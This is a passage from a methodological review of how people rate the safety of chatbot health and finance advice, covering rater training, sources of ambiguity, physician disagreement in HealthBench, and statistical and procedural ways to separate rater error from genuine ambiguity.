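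A rater's confidence can help decide which answers an expert should review. If the rater in the table sent the 30 least certain verdicts to an expert who made no mistakes, the expert would correct 12 errors, compared with 9 if the 30 verdicts were chosen at random. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 82%. The remaining 18 errors would include 6 that the rater had been 95% sure about, and some of these are likely to come from a misconception that other raters share.

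A "not sure" option does the same job more simply. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey on health advice, nearly half of the neutral judgements concerned wrong advice, compared with a third of all judgements, so an expert who checked the neutral ones first would have found wrong advice sooner. But raters need to feel free to use the option. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked workers to avoid it and counted it as a mistake. That makes sense when measuring accuracy, but it would discourage raters from reporting doubts that a safety team wants to hear.

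Teams can also use an AI system's confidence to decide which answers people should check. When Jain and colleagues accepted their fact-checker's confident verdicts and gave the rest to people, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people saw quotations. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points from a similar arrangement, but their study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception tests its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

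### Training that raises only agreement

Rater training may just teach everyone the same rule. If a guideline treats "see a doctor" as enough to make an answer safe, trained raters will agree more often, but they will all approve dangerous advice that ends with that phrase.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the components of frame-of-reference training separately against a carefully designed control group. The training content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice did improve accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. A short training session should therefore probably spend less time explaining the scale and more time having raters rate examples and learn what the experts decided.

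Training can also suppress useful disagreement. A rater who has been in debt may notice a risk in a loan recommendation that everyone else missed, then drop the concern when the trainer reveals the "correct" score. Keeping the ratings people gave before any discussion preserves a record of such objections.

The best way to check whether raters have only learned a rule is to test them on held-out answers, which experts have labelled but which weren't used in the guideline, the practice or the gold items. Ideally, a team would randomly assign raters to training or no training, give both groups the same held-out answers, and compare their sensitivity, specificity and d′ for each type of error. If training raises agreement but not d′, it has made the raters' judgments more alike without making them better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

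A test of how well raters identify unsafe advice needs to include many unsafe answers. With 50, the estimate for a rater who catches 60% of them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a small set can be used to compare groups of raters but not individuals.

Experts who did not write the guideline should label the held-out answers. Otherwise, a high score may show only that raters have learned the guideline, including any mistakes in it. The score should exclude answers on which the experts disagree, because rewarding raters for matching one side would train them to hide an unresolved disagreement.

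## When disagreement reflects real ambiguity

Some disagreements persist after training because neither rater has made a mistake. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for back pain. One nurse rates the answer safe because ibuprofen suits most adults. Another rates it unsafe because ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take blood thinners, and the user hasn't said whether they take them. The nurses know the same facts about ibuprofen but make different assumptions about the user. Their disagreement reflects ambiguity in the item or the criterion, which lets informed, careful raters reach different judgements.

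### Four sources of ambiguity

| Source | Health example | Finance example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about the user | A chatbot recommends ibuprofen without knowing whether the user takes blood thinners | A chatbot recommends paying off a mortgage early without knowing whether the user has other savings |
| A vague criterion | The guideline requires "appropriate advice to seek care", and the answer suggests a doctor "if it gets worse" | The guideline requires "a warning about risk", and the answer mentions only that all investments carry some |
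| Different tolerance for risk | A healthy 30-year-old has mild chest discomfort, and the answer suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow | A saver will retire in ten years, and the answer suggests keeping the whole pension in shares |
| Unsettled professional evidence | Doctors disagree about whether a healthy man of 55 should have a blood test for prostate cancer | Financial planners disagree about whether retirees can safely spend 4% of their savings each year |

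More information about the user would settle the first kind of case, and a clearer guideline would settle the second. Differences in risk tolerance are harder to resolve, because raters can agree on every fact and still disagree about the label. Suppose two raters both think an answer has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. If a rater believes that passing a harmful answer is r times as bad as flagging a harmless one, it makes sense to flag whenever the chance of harm is above:

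1 / (1 + r)

A rater who sets r at 99 flags anything above 1%, including this answer, while a rater who sets r at 19 passes it because they only flag anything above 5%. Medical and financial facts don't determine which value of r is right.

Unsettled evidence is mainly a reason for experts to disagree. A non-expert who guesses without ever having heard of the debate over prostate tests hasn't taken a side in it.

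Sources of disagreement can overlap with one another and with rater error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters mistakenly flagged a conversation because the user had written something harmful, although the instructions covered only the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing a harmful request, and the safety policy was unclear about whether that was acceptable.

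Another reply suggested tea for a cough, which a reader could take as medical advice. Most college-educated raters called it unsafe, while most raters with a high school education or less called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present the disagreement as a difference in perspective, but it could also come from a difference in medical knowledge. They acknowledge that vague policies and clashes of values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

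### The same advice for different people

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of advice. People with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 details, such as age, debts, health and family situation. OpenAI's o3 model then scored every chatbot answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile.

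One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggested a moderate cut in calories and regular exercise. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

| Average score over three chatbots | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
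| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". Two people could both understand an answer correctly but rate it 5 and 3 because they pictured different users.

The judge was a language model, and the researchers did not check its scores against human experts' scores. A model might mark advice down simply because the profile describes someone with many problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But scores rose for users with low vulnerability, so the model did not mark advice down every time it received a profile.

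A second experiment tested whether users could help by supplying the missing facts themselves. The researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, scores rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without the profile. People's choice of details was not the main problem, because the five they said they would be most likely to share largely matched the five that professionals considered most relevant to safety. On average, 4.5 of the five matched for health questions and 3.75 for finance.

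If a guideline doesn't specify who the advice is for, each rater has to imagine a user, and a researcher will see only that the raters' scores differ.

### Criteria that experts read differently

Even when a criterion looks precise, raters who understand an answer can disagree about how explicit it has to be. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, includes a case about a patient with long-standing diabetes, high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview that covered the warning signs. The physicians disagreed about whether such general advice met criteria that required specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care or a warning against changing medicines without a doctor.

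Broad criteria can produce very low agreement even among specialists. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes clinicians in the UK rated 288 answers to patients' questions, half written by a chatbot and half by the clinicians. Three clinicians scored each answer on six qualities. The reliability of one clinician's score (intraclass correlation) was 0.324 for whether the advice was actionable but only 0.087 for clinical accuracy. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 for accuracy would require averaging the scores of about 42 such clinicians.

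The clinicians may have understood "clinical accuracy" differently from one another because they had to apply it to questions about emotions and motivation as well as glucose readings. But the chatbot's answers averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, and uniformly high scores also lower the intraclass correlation. Reliability was only 0.102 for adherence to guidelines, even though Guo and colleagues clarified how to apply that criterion and actionability during the rating.

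### Why physicians split in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations in which physicians grade chatbot answers against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses it to compare several possible causes of disagreement. Each case in the data consists of a conversation, a chatbot's answer and one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

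The researchers first fitted a model that gives each physician and each criterion its own tendency towards "met":

label = overall average + physician's tendency + criterion's tendency + remainder

The model divides the variance of the labels as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

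Physicians differed little in overall strictness. A typical physician marked criteria as met about 7 percentage points more or less often than average (the square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07). Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement.

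The 81.8% of variation left over in the model includes both ambiguity and real differences between answers that physicians agree about, because the model has no term for the individual case. The rate of splits gives a rough way to separate the two. For a pair of yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the chance that the labels differ, or about 0.225 / 2 = 0.11. Subtracting the part due to physicians' differences in strictness leaves about 60% of the total variance. The rest of the 81.8%, 22 points or so, comes from some answers meeting their criteria better than others.

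Even the 60% reflects carelessness and inconsistency as well as ambiguity. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists gave the same reading on a second look only 53% of the time.

In HealthBench, the criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, depending on the method, though it had a much larger effect on whether an answer passed. Physicians disagreed slightly more often over criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only about 1% of the variation. On this evidence, vague criteria are not the main cause of the disagreement. However, there were only 34 criteria, and HealthBench describes them as consensus criteria,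 so perhaps few of them were badly worded.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the conversation through a separate group process. Some conversations lacked context or were unclearly phrased, and more information could resolve that uncertainty. Others involved genuine medical uncertainty that would remain even with more information.

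| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with a split | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split, meaning the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement, were 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when nothing was uncertain. They were 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39, in the first case and 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15, in the second. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to the odds.

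These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in which cases split. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information and split on 13.2% of those with no uncertainty, so a case's category is a weak predictor of whether they will split on it. The effect could still matter in practice. If the cases with missing information had split at the same rate as those with no uncertainty, there would have been about 500 fewer splits out of roughly 1,640, a 31% reduction. That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits, which the study could not test directly.

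The result for medical uncertainty is surprising, but the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not choosing a treatment, so the result doesn't show that they agree about unsettled medicine. Two physicians who disagree about prostate tests can agree that a good answer should explain both sides. They might well disagree if asked whether recommending the test is safe.

The other main limit is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Two very different situations would both produce splits in 22.5% of cases:

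- On every case, 87% of physicians would choose one label and 13% the other, perhaps because of occasional slips.
- On 45% of cases, physicians in general are evenly divided, and on the rest they all agree.

There might be no ambiguity in the first situation, while nearly half the cases could be ambiguous in the second. If the reference label comes from one randomly chosen physician, a rater who always gave the majority view of all physicians would match it 87% of the time in the first situation and only 78% in the second. A non-expert who scores 75% against such labels may therefore be doing much better than the score suggests.

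### Borderline answers

Physicians in HealthBench mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over those in between. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by how many physicians passed it. The pattern was weaker but remained when they left out the judgement they were trying to predict.

The study by Jamil and Schmitt, in which chatbots faced users determined to treat themselves, provides a clearer example. Two physicians sorted 1,200 answers into safe, unsafe and a middle category called "leaky". A leaky answer revealed something relevant about medicines but did not recommend one, give a dose or help the user obtain it. The physicians disagreed on 94 answers, and 69 of those disagreements (73%) involved the leaky category. In the other 25, one physician chose safe and the other chose unsafe.

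Only 48 answers (4%) were labelled leaky, the middle class, after the physicians had settled their disagreements. At least 21 of the 69 answers that one physician had called leaky must therefore have ended up as safe or unsafe. So discussion could settle whether many of these answers were safe or unsafe, although a settled label doesn't prove that the physician who changed their mind had been wrong.

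A middle category between safe and unsafe gives raters a place for doubtful answers, but it also gives them two boundaries to disagree about instead of one. Researchers who use one should report how many disagreements involve one rater choosing safe and another choosing unsafe, because those are more worrying than a disagreement about whether an answer is slightly too informative.

Larger panels make it easier to see where opinions differ. For *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 20 emergency physicians judged how urgently people with various symptoms needed care, with five judging each case. They could choose home monitoring, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department now. They could also mark two neighbouring levels as equally defensible.

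The panel of specialist physicians largely agreed on 450 of the 667 cases and split on the other 217. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863 in the first group and 0.041 in the second, but Linzmayer and colleagues grouped the cases by how much the physicians disagreed, so a large gap was expected. The share of cases that split the panel, about a third, is more informative.

More background may not prevent physicians from disagreeing. They disagreed on 37% of messages patients posted on Reddit, and on 30% of invented messages that came with information from a health record. Only 60 messages were invented, and they differed from the Reddit messages in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of more background.

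Letting physicians choose two levels also showed that people can agree that a case is ambiguous. Of the benchmark's 697 cases with a settled label, including some that kept labels from earlier datasets, 170 have a label that covers two neighbouring levels. If the form had allowed only one level, physicians who held the same view of such a case could have appeared to disagree. Non-expert raters would also need the option to choose two levels, and a fair scoring system would accept either level for these cases.

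### The case for one right label

Researchers have long treated disagreement among raters as a sign that someone is wrong, assuming that each item has one right label and that a good rating process will find it.

The case for treating some disagreement as error is unusually strong in safety, because whether advice causes harm doesn't depend on what raters think. If an answer recommends ten times the maximum dose of a painkiller, the effect on the liver is the same however many people approved the answer. Treating every split as a legitimate difference of opinion would also hide the shared misconceptions that safety tests are meant to find.

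Defenders of this view can also argue that ambiguous items just leave out necessary details. The question "Is this advice safe?" may have no single answer, but it usually has one once the person is specified, for example as a 70-year-old who takes a blood thinner. The HealthBench result on missing context fits this argument. A developer also has to turn the range of opinions into one decision about whether a chatbot may give the answer.

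In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed testing systems only on items that people agree about. This makes scores easier to interpret, but in a safety test it would remove many of the borderline answers that most need checking.

### The case for keeping the variation

The opposing view is that disagreement between labelers often carries information about the item. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, developed this view from experiments in which people read medical sentences and chose the relationship between two terms. One sentence described using DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader could infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't directly state this, and people disagreed. They all agreed about a sentence that named antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. The amount of disagreement showed which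 sentence was clearer, and a single label for each would have hidden that difference.

Aroyo and Welty also warn that detailed guidelines can remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force people to give answers they don't believe are right. This is a serious objection to calibration rounds that continue until everyone agrees.

They claim that experts are not necessarily better than the crowd. In their test, the crowd was 81% accurate overall and the medical experts were 79% accurate. But the task was to report what a sentence expressed, and the experts tended to read in relationships they knew to be true. Outside knowledge caused mistakes on this task, but judging a drug interaction requires it, so the result doesn't suggest that crowds can replace doctors in safety ratings.

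Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, extend the argument to how researchers score AI systems. They trace disagreement to differences between people, ambiguous material and the circumstances of the rating, since the same person may answer differently on another day. If researchers discard disputed items or reduce them to one label, a system may score better while its real difficulties stay hidden. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different labels can't all be right.

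The strongest version of this view allows that some opinions are better than others. A majority vote passes both an answer that 40% of informed raters consider dangerous and one that none of them do. A developer who keeps the individual ratings can see the difference and investigate the first answer.

Defenders of this view also accept that it has limits. Plank treats slips of attention as errors and agrees that it makes sense to assume a single correct answer to questions such as what the capital of Italy is. Basile and colleagues accept that there is less room for subjectivity on matters of fact. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) take a stronger position and describe the idea of "ground truth" as resting on a fallacy. That is hard to accept for a question such as whether two medicines are dangerous together.

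### Which view fits which safety question

When established facts settle whether advice is dangerous, there is one right label regardless of how raters vote, and a non-expert who misses it has made an error. If 70 of 100 crowd workers approve a drug combination that every pharmacist would reject, the 70–30 split shows how common the misconception is, which could help a developer decide which warnings to add. It is not evidence about whether the combination is safe. Disagreement is useful evidence about an item only when the raters know enough to judge it.

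When facts about the user are missing, it is usually best to label the answer separately for each kind of user. The ibuprofen answer can correctly be labeled safe for most adults and unsafe for people on blood thinners. Users may not mention that they take blood thinners, so raters should also check whether the answer warns people who do, a question with one right answer.

When a criterion is vague, whoever is responsible for the safety policy needs to decide what it means. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey of research on differing human views, describes a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022. In prescriptive rating, people apply one defined policy and set their own opinions aside. In descriptive rating, they give their own opinions so the researcher can see how opinions vary. A developer enforcing a rule about medicine doses needs prescriptive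 ratings, while a researcher studying how cautious the public wants chatbots to be needs descriptive ones. If the instructions don't specify which kind of rating is wanted, nobody can properly interpret the raters' disagreement.

The case for keeping the variation in ratings is strongest for risk tolerance. Raters who disagree about keeping a pension in shares may value growth and security differently, and more training shouldn't make them agree. But the saver bears the risk, so how much the saver could afford to lose matters more than the rater's own appetite for risk. Raters need to know that amount before they judge the advice.

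When professionals disagree, the reference label should record their split. A chatbot's answer can still be wrong about the state of the debate. For example, financial planners disagree about the 4% spending rule, but a chatbot that presents the rule as guaranteed has made a factual error.

A developer may also have to act before anyone has resolved the ambiguity, and then the severity of the possible harm matters more than what most experts think. Suppose one of five equally qualified doctors thinks an answer could kill someone, and the developer takes this as a 20% chance that the doctor is right. If wrongly passing such an answer is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the developer should block any answer with more than a 1% chance of being that dangerous. The developer should therefore block this one, even though four of the five doctors passed it.

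## How to tell rater error from ambiguity

Suppose ten non-expert raters judge two chatbot answers, and each answer gets six votes for "safe" and four for "unsafe". The first answer is to a user with a cold who is already taking the maximum adult dose of paracetamol, two 500 mg tablets four times a day. The chatbot suggests adding a hot lemon cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, which could damage the user's liver. The second answer is to a user with a £3,000 credit card debt at 24% interest and £3,000 in an emergency fund. The chatbot recommends clearing the debt with the fund, which would save about £720 a year in interest but leave the user with no savings if they lost their job.

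The two answers have identical agreement statistics, but the six people who passed the paracetamol answer made an error, while informed people could reasonably disagree about the debt answer. A judgement is a rater error if the rater would withdraw it after learning the relevant facts, reading carefully and understanding the instructions. A team can therefore test for error by supplying what the rater may have lacked and checking whether the judgement changes. The test results below for these two answers are illustrative.

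### Asking the same people again

The simplest test is to have the same people rate the same answers again a few weeks later, mixed in with others so the raters are less likely to remember them. Someone who misread a dose or clicked the wrong button will probably give a different label the second time.

Suppose ten people label the same answer twice. If six firmly believe it is safe and four firmly believe it is unsafe, nobody will change their label. If all ten are unsure, and each has a 60% chance of saying "safe" each time, the first round could easily produce the same six-to-four split, but on average 48% of them (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) would give a different label in the second.

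Suppose one rater who passed the paracetamol answer overlooked the user's dose the first time and flags the answer on the second reading. The other nine repeat their labels, and nobody changes their label for the debt answer. Re-rating has caught one slip, but five people still think the cold remedy is harmless. Re-rating can't distinguish their misconception from a considered opinion about debt, because both can be stable.

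Automated judges need the same test. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistently a language model rates the same generated text. Running a judge several times on each answer takes little effort and keeps a team from mistaking random variation for a real difference between the judge and people.

### Asking an expert panel

Suppose five pharmacists judge the paracetamol answer separately and all call it unsafe, while five debt advisers split three to two on the debt answer.

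The pharmacists' verdict is strong evidence that the six non-experts were wrong, especially because the pharmacists can point to the dose limit. But a small panel can be unanimous even when experts as a whole are not. If 20% of experts would pass an answer, five chosen at random would be unanimous about 33% of the time, and ten about 11% of the time.

The debt advisers' split makes ambiguity more likely, but one or two of them may have made a mistake.

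### Supplying the missing fact

A team can also add a fact to the item and have people rate it again. The result depends on whether the raters lacked a fact about the world or about the user.

For the paracetamol answer, the team tells raters that the remedy contains paracetamol and that the user is already taking the maximum dose. Suppose all ten raters now label the answer "unsafe". Both facts were already true when the raters first labelled the answer, so the original "safe" labels were errors.

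For the debt answer, the team writes two versions of the user's situation. In one, the user has a secure job and parents who would help in an emergency. In the other, the user's contract ends next month. If nine of the ten raters call the advice safe for the first user and eight call it unsafe for the second, then most of the original disagreement came from raters imagining different people, and neither group had made an error.

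Raters may disagree because an answer leaves out a fact. Adding that fact to the same answer tests this better than comparing different cases, which is what the HealthBench study did.

The added fact can also work as a hint. Raters who learn what is in a cold remedy may guess that the researchers want them to flag the advice. To check for this, the researchers can give some raters a true but irrelevant fact, such as the remedy's flavour, and see how many of them also change their labels.

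### Having raters explain and check their labels

A rater's reasons can show whether a label comes from a mistake. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) used written reasons to study disagreement over the relevance of search results. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second step in which people checked their own reasons and one another's.

Their task was natural language inference. People read two short texts and decided whether the second was true, false or undetermined, given the first. The researchers chose 500 items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four trained annotators, including one of the researchers, then worked in two rounds:

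1. Each annotator gave every item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could also answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Each annotator judged all 1,933, including their own, for a total of 7,732 judgements.

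A label counted as legitimate variation if at least one person who had chosen it still approved their own explanation for it, and as an error if nobody did.

Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of the other three annotators approved 82.8%. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 for the original labels to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that annotators still defended, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject increases agreement. The average number of different labels per item is more useful. It fell only from 1.76 to 1.50 after annotators checked their own work, so much of the disagreement was not due to mistakes they could recognise themselves.

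Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, but this figure seems to include every item with at least one withdrawn explanation. By their stricter definition, only 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, so at most 26% of the items contained one.

The study also shows why a team shouldn't discard labels just because they are unpopular. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowd workers for each of these items. Of the 100 labels with the least support from that crowd, the annotators themselves later judged only 35 to be errors. Ranking labels by approvals from the other annotators worked better, as 47 of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals were errors.

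Annotators did not always agree on what was a mistake. One text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and annotators had to decide whether preprints could cost as much as $5. One annotator said this was false because the price was 5 or 6 cents. The same annotator later rejected that explanation, presumably because the text only gave the lowest price, but two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

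Suppose the ten raters do the same exercise. One who flagged the paracetamol answer writes, "These drinks usually contain paracetamol, so this is a double dose." After reading it, four of the six who passed the answer withdraw their label. The other two still believe that nothing sold without a prescription can be dangerous, so they approve their own mistaken reason. Another rater flagged the answer because "lemon is bad for the stomach". The label is correct, but the reason is wrong and won't help the rater spot another double dose.

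On the debt answer, some raters write that the credit card costs far more than the savings earn, and others write that the user would have no money in an emergency. All ten keep their labels, but eight agree that the opposing reason makes sense.

This test works best when the raters have the knowledge they need. The texts in *VariErr NLI* contained most of what the annotators needed, but judging a health answer may require facts that none of the raters know.

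### Letting raters discuss the answer

Unlike a written reason, discussion lets people ask each other questions. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested when discussion can settle a dispute in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Each of their 316 crowd workers did one of two tasks. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. Others used a written definition to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

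The experiment had four stages, an hour apart:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. The researchers put workers into groups of three, with one dissenter for each disputed text. Everyone explained their label in a group chat.
3. The groups discussed the text again. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
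4. Workers saw each other's final choices and explained why the group had or hadn't agreed.

The "irresolvable" option let workers record a dispute without deciding who was wrong. After some workers dropped out, 308 group discussions remained, of which 206 began with two people against one and 102 with one against one.

Groups of workers were less likely to agree when members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' model, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower when everyone in a group cited personal taste than when nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called the question subjective because they had failed to settle it.

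Discussion also made workers more accurate on the 25 sentences with a known answer. A comparison group of 24 people reconsidered their labels alone, and another of 26 saw how others had voted but could not discuss the labels. Neither group improved significantly, so the arguments themselves probably helped. Groups that started two against one were no more likely to settle on the majority's label than to reach some other outcome, which suggests that dissenters did not simply give in.

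Groups sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, however. Groups whose members thought the text needed more expertise were more likely to agree on the wrong label, and groups that mentioned missing context were more likely to agree on the right one. Both results were barely statistically significant. The workers also expected a bonus if everyone in the group answered correctly, which gave them some reason to agree with each other.

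Suppose three of the ten raters discuss the paracetamol answer, and one knows what is in the cold remedy. They look at the ingredients and agree that the advice is unsafe. A group in which nobody knows the ingredients could agree just as readily that it is safe. On the debt answer, a group agrees that the right choice depends on the user's job and how much risk they can bear, and all three choose "irresolvable".

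### Separating the causes statistically

Statistical models can estimate how much each source contributes to disagreement across a whole set of answers. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides a rating into parts:

rating = overall average + answer + rater + rater's view of this answer + slip

The "answer" part is how unsafe the answer looks to raters in general, and the "rater" part is how strict the person usually is. The rater's view of this answer is a stable personal reaction to it. For example, someone who once lost their job may be lenient about most advice but always flag a suggestion to spend emergency savings. A slip is a momentary lapse caused by tiredness, distraction or a misread word.

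If each person rates each answer only once, researchers can't tell a rater's personal view from a slip. Suppose a usually lenient rater flags an answer about debt as unsafe. The flag could reflect a lasting belief about emergency savings or a brief lapse in attention, and the data would look the same either way. Recruiting more raters doesn't solve this, because each new rating could also reflect either a personal view or a slip.

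A second rating by the same person does separate them, because the view stays the same while the slip changes:

slip variance = ½ × average of (first rating − second rating)²

Suppose the variance left after accounting for differences between answers and between raters is 0.12, with "unsafe" scored as 1 and "safe" as 0. If raters change 10% of their labels when they rate the same answers again, the variance from slips is half that, 0.05, and personal views account for the other 0.07. If they change 24%, slips account for all 0.12. This assumes that raters don't remember their first labels, because a slip repeated from memory would look like a stable view.

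Without repeat ratings, researchers have to guess how much of the variation comes from rater error. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, suggest that slips could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation in HealthBench.

These estimates also help a team decide how to spend its budget. With the variances above, 0.07 between raters and 0.05 from slips, one person rating an answer ten times leaves an error variance of 0.07 + 0.05/10, or 0.075. Ten people rating it once each leave 0.12/10, or 0.012. It is therefore better to have raters judge a sample of answers twice to measure slips, and to spend the rest of the budget on more raters.

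The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, is more useful for examining individual ratings. For a yes-or-no label, its basic form is:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = D − S

P is the chance that the rater flags the answer, D is how unsafe the answer appears, and S is how reluctant the rater is to flag anything. If an average rater (S = 0) has a 40% chance of flagging the paracetamol answer, D is about −0.4. A more reluctant rater (S = 1) then has about a 20% chance of flagging it. Further terms, called facets, can represent the criterion or the occasion.

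If the four flags came from the four strictest raters, the split may reflect only different thresholds for flagging. Flags from raters who rarely give them are surprising and deserve a closer look, because those raters may know what is in the remedy. When the model gives a rater a 20% chance of flagging the advice, a flag from that rater is two standard deviations above the prediction.

Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, designed a model for combining labels for images. Like the Dawid and Skene model, it estimates the true labels and the quality of the raters together, but it also includes the difficulty of each item:

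chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

Even good raters do little better than guessing on very hard items. A rater with ability 2 has an 88% chance of being right on an item with easiness 1, but only a 55% chance when easiness is 0.1.

This model assumes that every item has one correct label, so it treats an ambiguous item as a very difficult one. It also can't represent an item that misleads capable people, because it gives any rater with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right on every item. If the ten raters seem equally able, the model will give "safe" the higher probability for the paracetamol answer because six of them chose it.

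In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in a framework that allows for more than one legitimate answer. They reanalysed the *VariErr NLI* data to see what determined whether one annotator approved another's explanation. On the model's scale, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 for particular pairings of judge and explanation writer, and 0.02 between writers.

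Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than difficult items alone. Four annotators provide limited evidence for that, and the variance between items was nearly as large as the variance between judges. The 16 pairings include each annotator judging their own work, so some of the pairing effect may come from people approving their own explanations.

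A statistical pattern can't establish that more than one label for the same answer is legitimate. Two people may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut, and two groups may differ because only one has the relevant expertise. Statistical models of the labels can help a team find answers that need checking, but someone still has to examine the reasons for the labels.

### When experts disagree

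People often infer from a split panel that the item is ambiguous. The argument runs like this:

1. The experts know the facts that bear on the answer.
2. Each expert's label is a careful judgement.
3. All the experts answered the same question.
4. If informed, careful people answer the same question differently, more than one label is defensible.
5. The item is therefore ambiguous.

Some of the experts may not know the relevant facts. A heart specialist may know little about an unusual skin medicine, and a mortgage adviser may have missed a change in pension rules. Their interests can also affect their judgment. Schaekermann and colleagues describe an early account of expert disagreement that lists incompetence, venality and ideology among its causes. An adviser who earns commission on investments may have a reason to dislike advice to pay off debt instead.

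Experts also sometimes mislabel an answer by accident. If each expert independently has a 5% chance of doing so, a panel of five has a 23% chance of at least one such error. A single dissenting label on such a panel is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity until the expert who gave it has looked at the answer again.

Experts may also disagree because they assumed different facts about the user. For example, one debt adviser may have pictured a nurse with a permanent job, while another pictured a freelancer. The item is then ambiguous, but adding a sentence about the user may remove the disagreement. If the instructions said to assume a secure income and one adviser overlooked this, the disagreement came from an error.

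If experts who are informed, careful and understand the question in the same way still disagree, more than one label is defensible almost by definition. The case for ambiguity is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the experts met those conditions. A team can check this by giving them the same facts about the user, having them write down their reasons, and asking whether a competent colleague could reasonably choose the other label. If three debt advisers still say "safe", two still say "unsafe", and all five accept that the other label is reasonable, the case for ambiguity is strong.

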